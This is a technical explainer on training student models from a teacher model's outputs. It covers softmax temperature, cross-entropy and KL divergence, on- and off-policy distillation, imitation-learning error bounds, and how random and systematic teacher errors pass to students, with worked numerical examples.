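# Training models on a teacher model's outputs: what behaviour and which errors transfer, and how teacher error is measured and limited

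## What a teacher model gives a student to learn from

A teacher is a model whose outputs are used to train another model, called the student. The student is often smaller, since the usual aim is a cheap model that keeps most of the ability of an expensive one, but it can also be the same size or larger. Distillation means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs, or the probabilities behind them. These outputs replace labels, answers and grades that people would otherwise have to write by hand, which is slow and costly. They also reflect the teacher's flaws. How much the student picks up those flaws depends partly on the form of the outputs, and all the forms use the same simple arithmetic.

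### From scores to probabilities

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and computes one number for each possible answer. These raw scores are the logits. They can be positive or negative and of any size; only the differences between them matter. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Most versions include a temperature $T$, which divides the logits beforehand:

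$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three answers have logits 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, raising $e$ to each logit gives 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Temperature 2 halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order stays the same, but the second answer's probability rises from about a seventh of the first's to more than a third.

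*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) explains why the probabilities are flattened. A good digit classifier might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Those ratios show which 2s look like 3s, but probabilities so close to zero have almost no influence on training. A higher temperature makes them large enough to affect it. The student uses the same high temperature during training and a temperature of 1 afterwards.

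Language models do the same thing with text, choosing from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols). Given "The capital of France is", the model computes a logit for every token, converts the logits to probabilities, picks a token such as "Paris", adds it to the text and repeats the process. A 300-token answer therefore involves 300 sets of probabilities, but the finished text contains only the token picked from each.

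### Comparing two sets of probabilities

Training needs a single number for how badly the student's probabilities $q$ match a target $p$. Cross-entropy is the usual one. It takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to each answer, which is large when that probability is small, and averages these using the target's probabilities as weights:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

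When the target is a single correct answer, only one term survives. When the target spreads its probability over several answers, cross-entropy stays above zero even for a perfect match, because the target is itself uncertain. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes that floor away, and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

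If the teacher gives the temperature-2 probabilities above and an untrained student gives each answer one third, the cross-entropy is 1.10, of which 0.83 is the teacher's own uncertainty and 0.27 is the KL divergence. The teacher does not change while the student trains, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the two models in this example gives 0.31 instead of 0.27. Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices and reverse KL over the student's. The direction matters a good deal when KL divergence is used as a training objective.

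### The forms of supervision

| Form | Example | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | A restaurant review comes back as "neutral" | Text output |
| Soft label | The same review: neutral 0.979, positive 0.008, negative 0.004 | Probabilities, ideally for every option |
| Generated answer | A complete English translation of a German sentence | Text output |
| Reasoning trace | The chain of divisions showing that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 | Text output, including the steps before the answer |
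| Token-by-token scores | The student writes a solution and the teacher assigns a probability to each token of it | Probabilities for text the teacher did not write |
| Preference judgement | Of two summaries, the second is better | Text output |

A teacher model can give a student either a hard label, which is a single answer, or a soft label, which gives a probability for each possible answer. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture whose hard label is "cat" and whose soft label is 0.72 cat, 0.20 fox, 0.06 dog and 0.02 rabbit. A student trained on the soft label also gets the information that this cat looks rather like a fox.

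Full soft labels require scores for the whole vocabulary, which *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls white-box access. Commercial services tend to offer less. The restaurant figures in the table come from *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide to a Google service that returns the log probability of each chosen token and of 1 to 20 alternatives. This provides nearly all of the soft label for a three-way classification, but omits most of the less likely tokens for open-ended text.

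Anyone who can query a teacher can collect its generated answers, because they are just text. A reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a teacher writes before its final answer, is also text, but the model's owner can withhold it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers get either a summary written by a different model or nothing. A student trained on those summaries would learn partly from the summarising model.

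In off-policy distillation, the student trains on answers or traces that the teacher wrote. A weakness of this method is that the student, when used, has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster play chess, and on-policy distillation to having someone grade each of your own moves.

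The same article gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The larger teacher gave low probability to the tokens that began the misleading phrases, so those received the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it. A token's score measures how likely the teacher was to write it at that point, which doesn't always match whether it is right. Song and Zheng add that a capable teacher can give misleading guidance once the student's text has gone wrong.

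A preference judgement carries the least information of the six, because it ranks existing answers without showing what a better one would look like.

### How the practice developed

Hinton and colleagues credit the idea to Rich Caruana and collaborators, who had compressed an ensemble (many models whose predictions are averaged) into a single model. In their own test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at temperature 20. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they raised its bias for the class "3". They chose the bias using the test set itself, which inflates the result, but the student could only have learned to recognise 3s from the probabilities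 the large network gave that class on images of other digits.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, extended distillation from labels to whole sentences. They trained a large translation model, used it to translate every sentence in the training set, and trained a small model on those translations instead of the human ones. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality, even though a single translation accounted for, on average, only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability in the German–English case.

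General-purpose language models then made it possible to generate the tasks as well as the answers. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 tasks written by people and prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 to invent more. This produced 52,445 instructions with answers, on which they trained GPT-3 itself. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, used the same method with answers from a different OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Later datasets also included reasoning traces. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) collected 1.2 million examples from the teacher QwQ-32B and trained a student with 7 billion parameters, which scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition.

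### Three things called error

In this literature, "error" can mean that the teacher is factually wrong, that it has an unwanted habit, or that the student fails to match the teacher. Each is measured with a different comparison, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Researchers check whether a teacher is wrong about the world by comparing its output with a reference label, an answer treated as correct because it came from an expert, a measurement or a checking program. The teacher error rate is the share of a stated set of inputs on which the output and the label differ. In an early check by Wang and colleagues, one author reviewed 200 generated examples and judged 58% of the answers correct and acceptable. Training on the data still raised GPT-3's score for overlap with reference answers on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. The most likely explanation is that the student was mainly learning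 how to respond to an instruction at all. Wang and colleagues observe that most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly correct.

A teacher can have unwanted habits that don't make its answers wrong. Fang and colleagues note that reasoning traces can be wordy or idiosyncratic in style, and a student that copies them exactly will copy that style too. In *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), by LMSYS, a group that develops open-source tools for language models, on-policy training gave the student no reward for solving the task, yet the student took on the teacher's shorter reasoning while its performance held steady. Shorter reasoning was the goal there, but nothing in the procedure limits it to wanted habits. Correctness filtering discards outputs whose final answer fails a check, so it doesn't remove unwanted habits from outputs with correct answers.

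Fidelity is how closely a student matches its teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured it by agreement, the share of inputs on which both models rank the same answer first, and by the average KL divergence from teacher to student. With a small digit-recognising network and a student of the same design, agreement passed 99%. With a deeper network and photographs in 100 categories, it stayed far below that, although the student again had the teacher's design and could in principle have matched it perfectly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that fidelity always fell short of 100%.

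A student can do better by departing from its teacher. In the photograph experiment, the student was more accurate than its teacher when it had little data to copy from, and it lost accuracy as it matched the teacher more closely. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, and so better than any one of them, closer matching helped slightly. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that language-model students that agreed more with the teacher also tended to do worse on two sets of arithmetic problems.

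High agreement between a student and its teacher is weak evidence that the student learned anything from the teacher. Stanton and colleagues point out that a model with 95% accuracy must agree with an unrelated model of 75% accuracy on at least 70% of inputs, because both are usually right.

### Random and systematic error

Two teachers with the same error rate can have very different effects on a student. Suppose each mislabels 10% of restaurant reviews. The first makes its errors at random. The second mislabels every sarcastic review as positive, and sarcastic reviews make up 10% of the total. With enough examples, a student of the first teacher can still learn the right rule, because most of the labels are correct for any recognisable kind of review. The rule that best fits the second teacher's labels includes the mistake about sarcasm.

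The scattered mistakes are random error, which varies unpredictably between similar inputs and so can average out. The sarcasm mistake is systematic error, which recurs on a recognisable kind of input. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) illustrates the difference with simulated data in which one variable raises another with a true slope of 0.50. Random error in the first variable shrank the estimated slope to 0.29. Adding one unit to every value left the estimated slope at 0.49 but made the values misleading, and collecting more data would not reveal the shift.

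The guide recommends asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer, which smooths out variation between runs but doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Changing the teacher may only replace one pattern of mistakes with another, since *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that different language models may have distinct systematic biases. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied strong students trained by weaker teachers, created artificial labels with both random mistakes and mistakes the student could easily imitate. It found that the structure of the mistakes, as well as their number, had a major effect.

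### From inputs to audit

In practice, training a student on a teacher's outputs takes five steps: choosing inputs, generating outputs, checking them, training the student and auditing the result. The inputs determine which of the teacher's systematic errors appear in the outputs. If a teacher misreads sarcasm, for example, this does no harm on a set of reviews that contains none. Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science before choosing a few. They generated several answers to each question with the teacher, which enlarged a source at least sixteenfold.

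Checking can mean running code against tests, comparing a final number with a known solution or having an expert read a sample. It works best where reference labels are easy to get, and it mostly catches wrong answers rather than habits. The audit after training has to test the student directly, against reference labels for accuracy and against the teacher for fidelity, on inputs not used in the earlier steps. Guha and colleagues did not use four of their test sets until their pipeline experiments were over, so none of their choices could have been tuned to those tests.

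## How the teacher's output becomes a training signal

Training changes the student's parameters in small steps that lower a loss, such as cross-entropy. The gradient, which sets the direction of each step, is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Distillation methods differ in which loss they use and in whether a person, the teacher or the student wrote the text they compute it on.

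### Mixing true labels with soft labels

Where true labels exist, Hinton and colleagues recommend training on them and on the teacher's soft labels together. Write $t_i$ for the teacher's probability of answer $i$, $s_i$ for the student's, and $y$ for the true label. The loss is a weighted average of two cross-entropies:

$$\text{loss} = (1-\alpha)\,H(y,\,s) + \alpha\,T^2\,H(t^{(T)},\,s^{(T)})$$

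The superscript marks probabilities computed at temperature $T$, while the true-label term uses temperature 1. Giving the true-label term considerably less weight generally produced the best results.

The gradient of the soft-label term follows from the logarithm of softmax, $\log s_i = z_i/T - \log\sum_j e^{z_j/T}$. A small rise in the logit $z_i$ adds to $\log s_i$ at a rate of $1/T$, through the first part. Through the second part, it lowers the log probability of every answer at a rate of $s_i/T$. Averaging these effects with the teacher's probabilities as weights, and changing the sign, gives

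$$\frac{\partial H(t,s)}{\partial z_i} = \frac{s_i - t_i}{T}$$

Training subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from each logit, so a logit rises when the student's probability is below the teacher's. For example, if a teacher gives three answers probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 2, and an untrained student gives each one third, the gradients are about −0.17, 0.04 and 0.12, so training raises the first logit and lowers the other two.

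That formula does not depend on whether the teacher is correct. At temperature 1, the two terms of the loss combine into a single target, $\alpha t_i + (1-\alpha) y_i$, so a true label with a small weight only slightly reduces a confident teacher error. For example, if the teacher gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.80 and the true label has a weight of 0.1, the student's target for the wrong answer is 0.72.

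The factor $T^2$ keeps the two terms in balance. At high temperatures the soft-label gradient is approximately $(z_i - v_i)/(NT^2)$, where $z_i$ and $v_i$ are the student's and teacher's logits and $N$ is the number of answers, provided each model's logits average zero. Without the factor, a tenfold rise in temperature would shrink this gradient about a hundredfold. Under the same approximation, high-temperature distillation amounts to matching the teacher's logits directly, which was Caruana's earlier method.

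Lower temperatures give less weight to answers with very negative logits. Those logits could be mostly noise, because the teacher's training hardly constrained them, or they could hold useful information. In Hinton and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, every temperature above 8 worked about equally well for students with 300 or more units per layer. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly better, which suggests that a very small student gains from ignoring the least likely answers.

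### Training on text the teacher wrote

A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. The natural extension of soft-label training is to match the teacher's probabilities over all possible answers:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{y} t(y\,|\,x)\,\log s(y\,|\,x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is now a complete answer. Nobody can compute this sum, because even 20-word sentences have about $10^{94}$ possibilities with the 50,000-word vocabulary that Kim and Rush used for English–German translation.

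Sampling avoids the problem, because the average of $-\log s(y\,|\,x)$ over answers the teacher writes at temperature 1 is an unbiased estimate of the whole sum. This average is also the ordinary loss for fine-tuning on those answers. Lowering cross-entropy also lowers forward KL, so fine-tuning on teacher-written text moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities without using them.

Kim and Rush mentioned sampling but trained on one translation per sentence, found by beam search. Beam search keeps several partial translations at each word and extends the most probable ones. For German–English, even the five best translations together covered only 2.8% of the teacher's probability, so the student learned the teacher's top choice rather than the spread of its choices.

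The sampling method changes how often a teacher's mistakes appear in its text. Suppose the teacher gives a mistake a probability of 0.2 at some point. Text sampled at temperature 1 contains the mistake 20% of the time. Temperature 0.5 squares the odds, from 1 to 4 to 1 to 16, which lowers the share to 6%. Always taking the most likely token removes the mistake. For a mistake with probability 0.8, the same three settings give 80%, 94% and 100%. An error rate measured under one setting can therefore be badly wrong for training data generated under another.

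Kim and Rush also tried a version that uses the true labels, here human translations, to choose among the teacher's outputs. The teacher produced up to 35 candidate translations for each sentence, and the student trained on the one that overlapped most with the human translation.

### Drift, and two classical bounds

A student trained only on teacher-written text can accumulate errors when it has to continue from its own text. One unusual token can create a context that its training data never covered, where the student is more likely to make another error.

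The theory comes from imitation learning, in which a robot or program learns by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives two bounds on the damage. Let a task have $L$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. A state is the situation at a given step. For a language model, this is the prompt and the text so far.

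Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher on an average fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the teacher visits. Then

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + L^2\varepsilon$$

The student can leave the teacher's path at any of $L$ steps, with average probability $\varepsilon$ per step, and leaving it can add a loss of up to 1 at each of up to $L$ steps. The bound has to cover the worst case because it assumes nothing about the student's behaviour off the path.

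That worst case is possible. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a student predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. A student with a 1% error rate would average one mistake in a 100-item sequence if it were always given the correct previous item. If it had to rely on its own previous predictions, their formula gives about 29 mistakes.

The linear bound needs two different assumptions. The disagreement rate $\varepsilon$ must now hold on the states that the student itself visits. And if the student takes one wrong step and the teacher then takes over, the extra cost must be at most $u$. Then

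$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uL\varepsilon$$

The proof compares a series of hybrids, in which the student acts for a number of steps and the teacher finishes the task. Giving the student one more step changes the outcome only if they disagree at that step, and then by at most $u$. Summing these changes over all $L$ steps gives the bound. With $L = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 2$, the extra cost is at most 0.2, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound. Doubling $L$ raises these limits to 0.4 and 40.

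The improvement depends on the teacher being able to recover from the student's mistakes. If it can't, $u$ may be as large as $L$, and the linear bound becomes quadratic too. Both bounds compare the student with the teacher, so neither limits the teacher's own errors, which are already counted in $J(\text{teacher})$.

DAgger, an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, aims to make $\varepsilon$ small on the states the student itself reaches. It trains a student on the teacher's demonstrations, runs that student, records the action the teacher would have taken in each state the student reached, adds these state-action pairs to the data and trains again. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

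### When the bounds are too pessimistic, or not pessimistic enough

Off-policy training can do much better than the quadratic bound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied students trained with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss language models use. For a teacher that always acts the same way in the same state, they proved that the student's shortfall is at most of order

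$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the range of the total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the student could adopt. Length does not appear. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, $R$ is 1 however long the answer is. If every step earns its own reward, $R$ grows with length, and so does the shortfall, but linearly. The reason is that the logarithmic losses of the tokens add up to the loss for the whole sequence, so training controls how far complete sequences differ.

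The result assumes that the student can represent the teacher exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. Under those assumptions, Foster and colleagues also showed that querying the teacher on the student's own states brings no general improvement, so any advantage of on-policy training must come from some further feature of the problem.

A student too small to represent its teacher is one such case, though it doesn't clearly favour on-policy training. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compared the student that training produces with the best possible student of the same kind. In the worst case, the trained student's squared distance from the teacher was larger than the best student's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to output length. This holds for any loss that sums a separate term for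 each token, including the losses used in on-policy methods. Other procedures avoid this growth in theory, but they take far too much computation.

The case for on-policy training is stronger when the teacher makes random errors. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model the teacher as a clean policy that is replaced by noise with probability $\eta$ at each step. The student has to match the clean policy. If it learns from teacher-written sequences, the number of examples it needs grows roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-L}$, the inverse of the probability that a sequence of length $L$ contains no noise. At 1% noise and 500 steps, fewer than 1 sequence in 100 is clean. If the student can query the noisy teacher on states the student itself reaches, the number of examples grows only polynomially with length, because noise in the teacher's answer at one step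 no longer alters the states that follow.

Those results assume that the noise is known. Sriraman and colleagues extend them to unknown noise when the clean policy is deterministic, but the number of queries needed rises without limit as $\eta(1+\rho)$ approaches 1, where $\rho$ is the largest probability of any one action under the noise. If the noise always produces the same wrong answer, $\rho$ is 1 and the teacher has to be right more than half the time in each state. A teacher that makes the same error most of the time on some kind of input fails that condition, and on-policy training does not protect against that error.

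### On-policy distillation, step by step

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, turned the idea behind DAgger into a method for text:

1. Start with a student that already writes usable answers, usually after ordinary fine-tuning.
2. Give it a prompt and have it write an answer at temperature 1.
3. Run the teacher over that answer to get its next-token probabilities at every position.
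4. Measure the divergence between teacher and student at each position and average over the answer.
5. Take a gradient step that lowers the average, then repeat with the updated student.

A setting $\lambda$ fixes the share of training text that the student writes. At 0 the method is ordinary distillation on a fixed set of texts, and at 1 it is fully on-policy. The gradient step ignores how changing the student would change the text it writes. Agarwal and colleagues found that this made training stable and saved computation.

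The version from Thinking Machines Lab scores only the tokens that the student wrote. Each token's credit is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's, and doesn't include the token's effect on later ones. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the credit is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the credit is +0.6. The teacher can process the whole answer in a single pass, while the student, which is smaller, does the slow work of generating it.

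*MiniLLM*, by Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), does count later effects by including in each token's credit the log ratios of all the tokens after it. This gives the correct gradient for reverse KL over whole sequences. The estimates were noisy, however, and favoured short answers so strongly that students produced empty ones. Small students also learned to repeat phrases, because the teacher gave repetition high scores. Gu and colleagues dealt with these problems by computing the next-token part of the gradient exactly, dividing the credit by length and giving the teacher's probabilities a 20% weight in the sampling.

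Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. The repeated phrases show a limit of this argument. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the teacher may well assign high probability to another repetition, even though it would rarely have started the loop.

### Forward and reverse KL

In *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out that either model can write the text and either direction of KL can compare the probabilities at each token, though on-policy training usually uses reverse KL and off-policy training forward KL. If the student can match the teacher, both directions have the same best solution, and close to that solution they give nearly the same gradient.

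They part ways when the student can't match the teacher. Suppose a teacher gives three possible tokens 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and a limited student can produce only one of two patterns:

| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the even pattern because it heavily penalises a student that gives low probability to tokens the teacher often writes. But a student with this pattern writes the middle token a third of the time, and the teacher hardly ever does, so training with forward KL can create errors that the teacher doesn't make. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated pattern, which avoids the middle token but rarely produces one of the teacher's two main answers, so a student trained with reverse KL can lose some of the teacher's variety.

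Zucchet and Linderman give an exact formula for the first effect. When forward-KL training has converged, the student's average entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, equals the teacher's entropy plus the remaining KL divergence, so a student that matches the teacher less closely is more uncertain. They also trained a small Qwen3 student with three larger teachers and both sources of text. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every combination, while changing who wrote the text had an effect two to three times smaller. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best KL direction depends on the task.

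### How fast a student picks up a rare choice

The two directions also differ in speed. At a point where only two continuations are possible, one of them a mistake, the teacher makes the mistake with probability $q$ and the student with probability $p$. The student's log-odds of making the mistake, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal the mistake's logit minus the alternative's. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how quickly these log-odds change.

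Under forward KL, the gradient on the mistake's logit is $p - q$, as in soft-label training at temperature 1. The gradient on the alternative's logit is $q - p$. A step of size $\eta$ (here the learning rate) moves the two logits by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the log-odds change by

$$2\eta\,(q - p)$$

Reverse KL is $p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is the student's log-odds minus the teacher's. But training changes logits, and $p$ responds to a change in the mistake's logit at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is tiny when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. Multiplying the two, and again counting both logits, gives a change of

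$$2\eta\,p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Now let the teacher make the mistake 20% of the time and the student 0.07% of the time. Forward KL gives $2 \times (0.2 - 0.0007)$, or about 0.4 per visit in units of the learning rate. For reverse KL, the log-odds are −1.39 and −7.26, a gap of 5.88. Multiplying by $p(1-p)$, about 0.0007, and by 2 gives about 0.008, nearly fifty times less. The difference shrinks quickly as the mistake becomes more common in the student:

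| Student's rate $p$ (teacher's rate 0.2) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | 0.40 | 0.008 |
| 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

A student that makes a mistake 0.07% of the time writes it about once in every 1,400 times it reaches that point in the text. If training scores only the tokens the student writes, the teacher's higher probability for the mistake directly reinforces it only on that one occasion. Song and Zheng describe the same gap when a written token is penalised: the penalty doesn't show which token should replace it, and most of the freed probability goes to options the student already favoured.

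Both directions of KL push the student until it matches the teacher's rate, so reverse KL slows the learning of a rare mistake but doesn't prevent it. It should also slow the learning of a rare skill, since the formula is the same for good and bad choices. This helps explain why on-policy training normally follows a round of fine-tuning on teacher text. Thinking Machines Lab notes that such fine-tuning, which uses forward KL, can introduce tokens the student would not otherwise write. It can also introduce the teacher's mistakes, which are then no longer rare in the student's output when training with reverse KL begins.

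The derivation assumes that training can move each logit independently. In a real network, all the logits depend on shared parameters, and common optimisers rescale each step. Li and colleagues tested the prediction by planting errors in teachers. They found that the prediction was right about which direction of KL passed on a rare error within a short run, but wrong about the speed.

### Going beyond the teacher

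An on-policy student need not stop at the teacher's probabilities. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrite reverse-KL distillation as reinforcement learning, that is, training on rewards. The reward is $\log(t/r)$, where $r$ is the probability under a third, reference model, and a penalty keeps the student close to that reference. Ordinary distillation weights reward and penalty equally. Multiplying the reward by $\lambda$ (no longer the share of student-written text) changes the target to

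$$\log s = \log t + (\lambda - 1)(\log t - \log r)$$

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\lambda$ above 1, the student continues past the teacher in the direction that leads from the reference to the teacher. When Yang and colleagues made specialist teachers by further training copies of one model, this extrapolation produced a single student that outperformed all of them in mathematics and programming.

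Extrapolation magnifies the differences between the teacher and the reference. If the reference makes the right choice 50% of the time and the teacher 80%, $\lambda = 1.25$ sets a target of 85%. But if the teacher makes a mistake 20% of the time and the reference 2%, the target for that mistake is 32%. If the reference rate is 0.07%, the target rises to 52%, but a student starting from that rate moves toward it hardly any faster than it would without extrapolation, because the push toward the mistake grows only from 0.008 to 0.010. Extrapolation is therefore most dangerous for mistakes the student already makes occasionally.

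The reference model is usually the student's own starting point. For a small student trained by a large teacher, Yang and colleagues got better results by using the teacher as it was before its reinforcement learning, because the reward then reflects what that training added rather than differences due to size. This requires access to the earlier model, which outsiders often lack.

### A better-informed copy as teacher

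In self-distillation, the teacher and student are versions of the same model, but the teacher has extra information in its prompt. Song and Zheng list worked solutions, demonstrations and feedback on an earlier attempt as examples. The student answers the question without this information. The teacher then assigns probabilities to each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns to answer as if it had the extra information. This doesn't require a stronger model, but the teacher shares the student's misconceptions, and any that the extra information doesn't address stay in the training signal.

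Extra information also makes the teacher more certain, and this certainty can increase as training continues. Zucchet and Linderman trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on multiple-choice chemistry questions. With reverse KL, the student's outputs became less varied, which made the next teacher's outputs less varied too, until the entropy collapsed. The entropy also collapsed when the teacher was always the latest student. Using a slowly updated average of past students as the teacher prevented the collapse, unless the divergence was pure reverse KL.

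### When only the text is available

When a teacher returns only text, the standard method is to fine-tune the student on that text. This limits training to forward KL, because reverse KL requires the teacher's probability for tokens the student chose. The student also learns only from prefixes the teacher wrote, so it may drift when it has to continue from its own.

If a service will continue a text that someone else began, the teacher can sample one token at each position of the student's answer. Training on those tokens gives an unbiased estimate of forward KL on the student's own states. Li and colleagues' forward-KL runs work this way. Through an ordinary text service, a 300-token answer could need 300 separate requests, whereas a teacher whose probabilities are available needs one pass.

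If the service lists probabilities for only the most likely tokens, how developers handle the rest affects the student. They can rescale the listed probabilities to add up to 1, or group all other tokens into one extra category. In Zucchet and Linderman's simulations, these options produced students with noticeably different entropy from the same teacher.

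## Theory: what a student can learn from an imperfect teacher

A student's error rate can't be far from its teacher's unless the two models often disagree. Let $e_T$ be the teacher error rate on some set of inputs, $e_S$ the student's error rate on the same inputs, and $d$ the share of them on which the two give different answers. Then

$$e_T - d \;\le\; e_S \;\le\; e_T + d$$

Wherever the student is wrong, either the teacher is wrong too or the two disagree, so $e_S \le e_T + d$. The same argument with the roles swapped gives $e_T \le e_S + d$.

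If a teacher is wrong on 8% of inputs and a student disagrees with it on 3%, the student's error rate is between 5% and 11%. It is 5% if every disagreement corrects a teacher mistake, and 11% if every disagreement replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Measuring the disagreement only requires running both models, but measuring the teacher's error rate requires reference labels.

Distillation lowers $d$, which moves the student's error towards the teacher's rather than towards zero. A student can beat its teacher only by disagreeing with it where the teacher is wrong. Most of the theory concerns when training produces such disagreements.

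### Averaging out random errors

Suppose two teachers each mislabel 20% of restaurant reviews, the first at random and the second on exactly those that mention prices. A majority vote shows how fast the random errors average out.

Suppose the student gives each kind of review the label that the teacher used most often for it. With one label per kind, a student of the first teacher is wrong 20% of the time. With five labels per kind, the majority is wrong only if at least three of them are, which happens 5.8% of the time. With 25, the student is wrong 0.04% of the time. A student of the second teacher is wrong 20% of the time however many labels it sees.

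With enough data, the first student makes no errors, so it disagrees with its teacher on the 20% of inputs that the teacher gets wrong. The second student matches its teacher on every input, including the 20% that the teacher gets wrong. High agreement with the teacher is therefore a bad sign when the teacher's errors are random, and it doesn't show that the student is correct when they are systematic.

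Averaging works only if right labels outnumber wrong ones for each kind of input. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a paper on datasets extracted from scientific papers, gives the example of a unit convention misread in the same way in every paper that uses it. Such errors can outnumber the correct values for that kind of input, and then no purely statistical method can tell the two apart.

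A student also needs several labels per prompt. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), students trained on a single sampled answer per prompt had more noise than a model fine-tuned directly, and the excess rose from 0.161 to 0.181 as the teacher's temperature increased from 0.5 to 2.

### Which errors a student can represent

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that when one model labels data for another, the label is usually a fixed function of the input. Such a teacher makes no random errors, because it labels a given review correctly every time or wrongly every time. Whether its mistakes average out then depends on whether the student can find a pattern in them. A student that can memorise every training review could reproduce even the first teacher's scattered mistakes.

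Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for squared error and a class of linear students. In their main case, the student can represent some patterns and filters out the rest:

$$\text{student's error} = A + \|Pe\|^2$$

Here $e$ is the teacher's error as a function of the input, $P$ keeps only the part of $e$ that the student can represent, and $A$ is the error the student would have even with perfect labels.

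Suppose $A$ is 2 and the teacher's squared error is 5, the sum of a component of size 4 and another of size 1. A student that can represent only the smaller component has an error of 3, and one that can represent only the larger has an error of 6. Li and Cai give an example with the same totals, in which the teachers' own errors don't indicate which result will follow.

Unlabelled data can't settle the question either. In another example adapted from theirs, each input consists of three fair coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each worth +1 or −1. The teacher outputs $2u + z + v$. The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns $2u + z$.

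| True answer | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 |

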